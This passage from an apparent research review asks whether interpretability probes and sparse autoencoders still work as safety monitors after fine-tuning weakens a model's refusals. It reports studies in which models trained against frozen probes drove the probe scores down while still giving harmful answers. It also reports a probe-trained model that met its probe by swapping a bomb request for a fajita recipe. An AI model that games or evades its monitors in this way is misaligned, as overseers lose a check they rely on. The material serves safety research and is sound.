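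This comparison sets a higher bar for Latent Guard than the safety argument requires, because none of the models had stopped refusing harmful requests. If fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals, a monitor that still caught 23% of harmful requests would catch more than the model refused. But the word-count classifier would do about as well, and Llama Guard 3 would do better than both. Fine-tuning the model can't damage the word-count classifier or Llama Guard 3, because neither uses the model's activations.

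For judging requests, then, the obvious alternative to interpretability is an outside classifier, which fine-tuning the model doesn't change. Internal activations did have one clear advantage in these tests, on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. There, linear probes trained on 2,000 examples per class had an AUC 0.11 higher than a text classifier trained on the same examples. The larger potential advantage is in detecting things the request doesn't reveal, such as whether the model is deceiving the user, but the head-to-head test by Cao and colleagues doesn't cover those.

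### A concept can survive when the tool doesn't

Several studies show that a model can lose its refusals and keep its representation of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction from three chat models and then trained new probes for moral content, which were still 100% accurate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) removed the refusal direction from the activations of four chat models, and refitted detectors still identified harmful prompts with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) found that two small models could distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only sounded aggressive before any alignment training. If pretraining creates this distinction, it isn't surprising that removing refusals leaves it in place.

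But a newly trained probe shows only that the concept survived. The safety argument is about tools built before fine-tuning, which can fail even if the concept remains. In the study by Cao and colleagues, frozen probes applied just before the answer kept 38% of their separation in versions with weakened refusals, while probes refitted to each version kept 67%, so refitting recovered a little under half of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar split for a probe unrelated to harm. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell to 0.792.

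Probe position may also help explain why Duan found so many failures after LoRA fine-tuning. Those probes used the last token of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues found the damage. Duan's harmful prompts were also harder to classify from the start, with a median AUC of 0.946, so there was more room for AUC to fall. Duan didn't report refusal rates, so the study can't show whether the monitors failed before or after the models' behaviour changed.

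Duan tested an option between keeping the old tool unchanged and training a new one. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. It repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or reached 0.70, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information recovered almost completely. The method requires access to both models, which an outside auditor may not have.

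For detecting harmful requests, it is enough that the concept survives fine-tuning, because labelled examples are plentiful and retraining a probe on them is easy. An auditor looking for dangers nobody has thought of has no such examples, and would need a tool whose features still mean what they did before fine-tuning.

### Training against the probes

Developers might also use a probe's score as a training signal, rewarding the model for activations that look harmless. Karnofsky worried that the model would learn to hide the problem. Two studies tested whether probes could still detect the problem after this training.

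Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had the small model Gemma-3-1B write several replies to each toxic comment. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic ones. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to about 15%. Probes retrained afterwards had an AUC of 0.93 when one probe had picked the replies and 0.99 when ten had. When a text classifier picked the replies instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but the retrained probes had an AUC of only 0.77.

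That last figure is suspicious because older probes that the researchers had kept out of training scored 0.87 on the same model. A probe fitted to the new activations should normally do at least as well as one fitted to the old ones. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. The finding that retrained probes still worked seems more reliable than the ranking of the methods.

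*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put more direct pressure on the probe by training the model specifically to lower the probe's score. It used a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a version of Mistral 7B without a moderation mechanism. When the probes stayed frozen, the models soon met this target completely but kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much less common.

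After training with the updated probes, newly fitted probes could still separate harmful from harmless text, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. The models therefore still represented the difference when processing this text, even though training against a frozen probe had made that probe useless. However, the new probes were trained and tested on answers from an existing dataset, and they might do worse on harmful answers the models wrote themselves.

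Wehner and Fritz saw little evasion when they used the probe to choose between replies, possibly because the model never received a signal about how to change its activations to lower the score. When they added the probe's score directly to the training loss, the probes used for training became slightly less accurate, and retrained probes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Does detection fix anything?

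A company that hosts the model can respond to an alarm by blocking the harmful request, which prevents harm even if the model would have complied. Blocking requests would not be enough if the model had become untrustworthy in general, and the company would have to withdraw or retrain it.

Interpretability might also help with the retraining. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful. Training against updated probes also reduced harmful answers. Removing the refusal direction raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07. That result is less impressive because the probe-trained models rarely refused explicitly, so they had little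 refusal behaviour to remove.

Both methods are still forms of fine-tuning, so they support using interpretability to improve alignment training rather than to replace it.

### Who runs the monitor?

Someone who fine-tunes open weights can ignore the developer's monitor, just as they can ignore the methods Perin and colleagues discuss for restoring safety after an attack. The only protections that don't depend on the user's cooperation are those built into the model before release, such as sturdier refusals. This gives behavioural alignment an advantage over interpretability in this setting.

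Monitoring is more promising in the setting Cao and colleagues had in mind, where a company fine-tunes a model for customers and keeps control of the weights. The customer's data can be harmless and the damage to refusals accidental, and the company can run a probe on every request with almost no extra computation. Monitoring can also help against malicious customers if they don't know about the monitor or can't influence it. But a probe's surviving ordinary fine-tuning is only weak evidence that it would survive a deliberate attack.

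### Are SAEs the right tool?

Almost all the evidence that interpretability can outlast refusals comes from linear probes, which need no dictionary of features. SAEs have also done worse than probes in some practical tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and linear probes did better, especially on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

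This counts against using SAEs to monitor for known dangers, but it doesn't settle whether they are useful for finding unknown ones. A probe can detect only what someone has thought to label, while OpenAI used an SAE to find the toxic persona feature without labelled examples of it. Google also released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, so it hadn't abandoned SAEs. Still, the safety argument seems to support interpretability in general better than it supports SAEs, and someone who only needs to detect harmful requests has little reason to start with an SAE.

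### What counts as harmful?

Even if we could read a model's internals perfectly, we would still need a standard for judging them. For example, when researchers asked the Llama model trained against probes for a tutorial on making a bomb, it explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer met the probe's standard because it was harmless, but it was not what anyone would want from an assistant. The researchers acknowledge that a probe doesn't specify what a good response looks like. Choosing an objective that does is the problem of outer alignment.

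The same problem affects monitors that play no part in training, because a probe is trained on examples that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless. One of the harmful requests in the study by Cao and colleagues asks for a list of effective tools for collecting email addresses from websites. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama complied with it, and the end-of-request probe still scored it as harmful. Researchers and salespeople use such tools as well as spammers. The probe can show that the model still represents the request in much the same way as before, but someone has to decide whether answering it was a failure.
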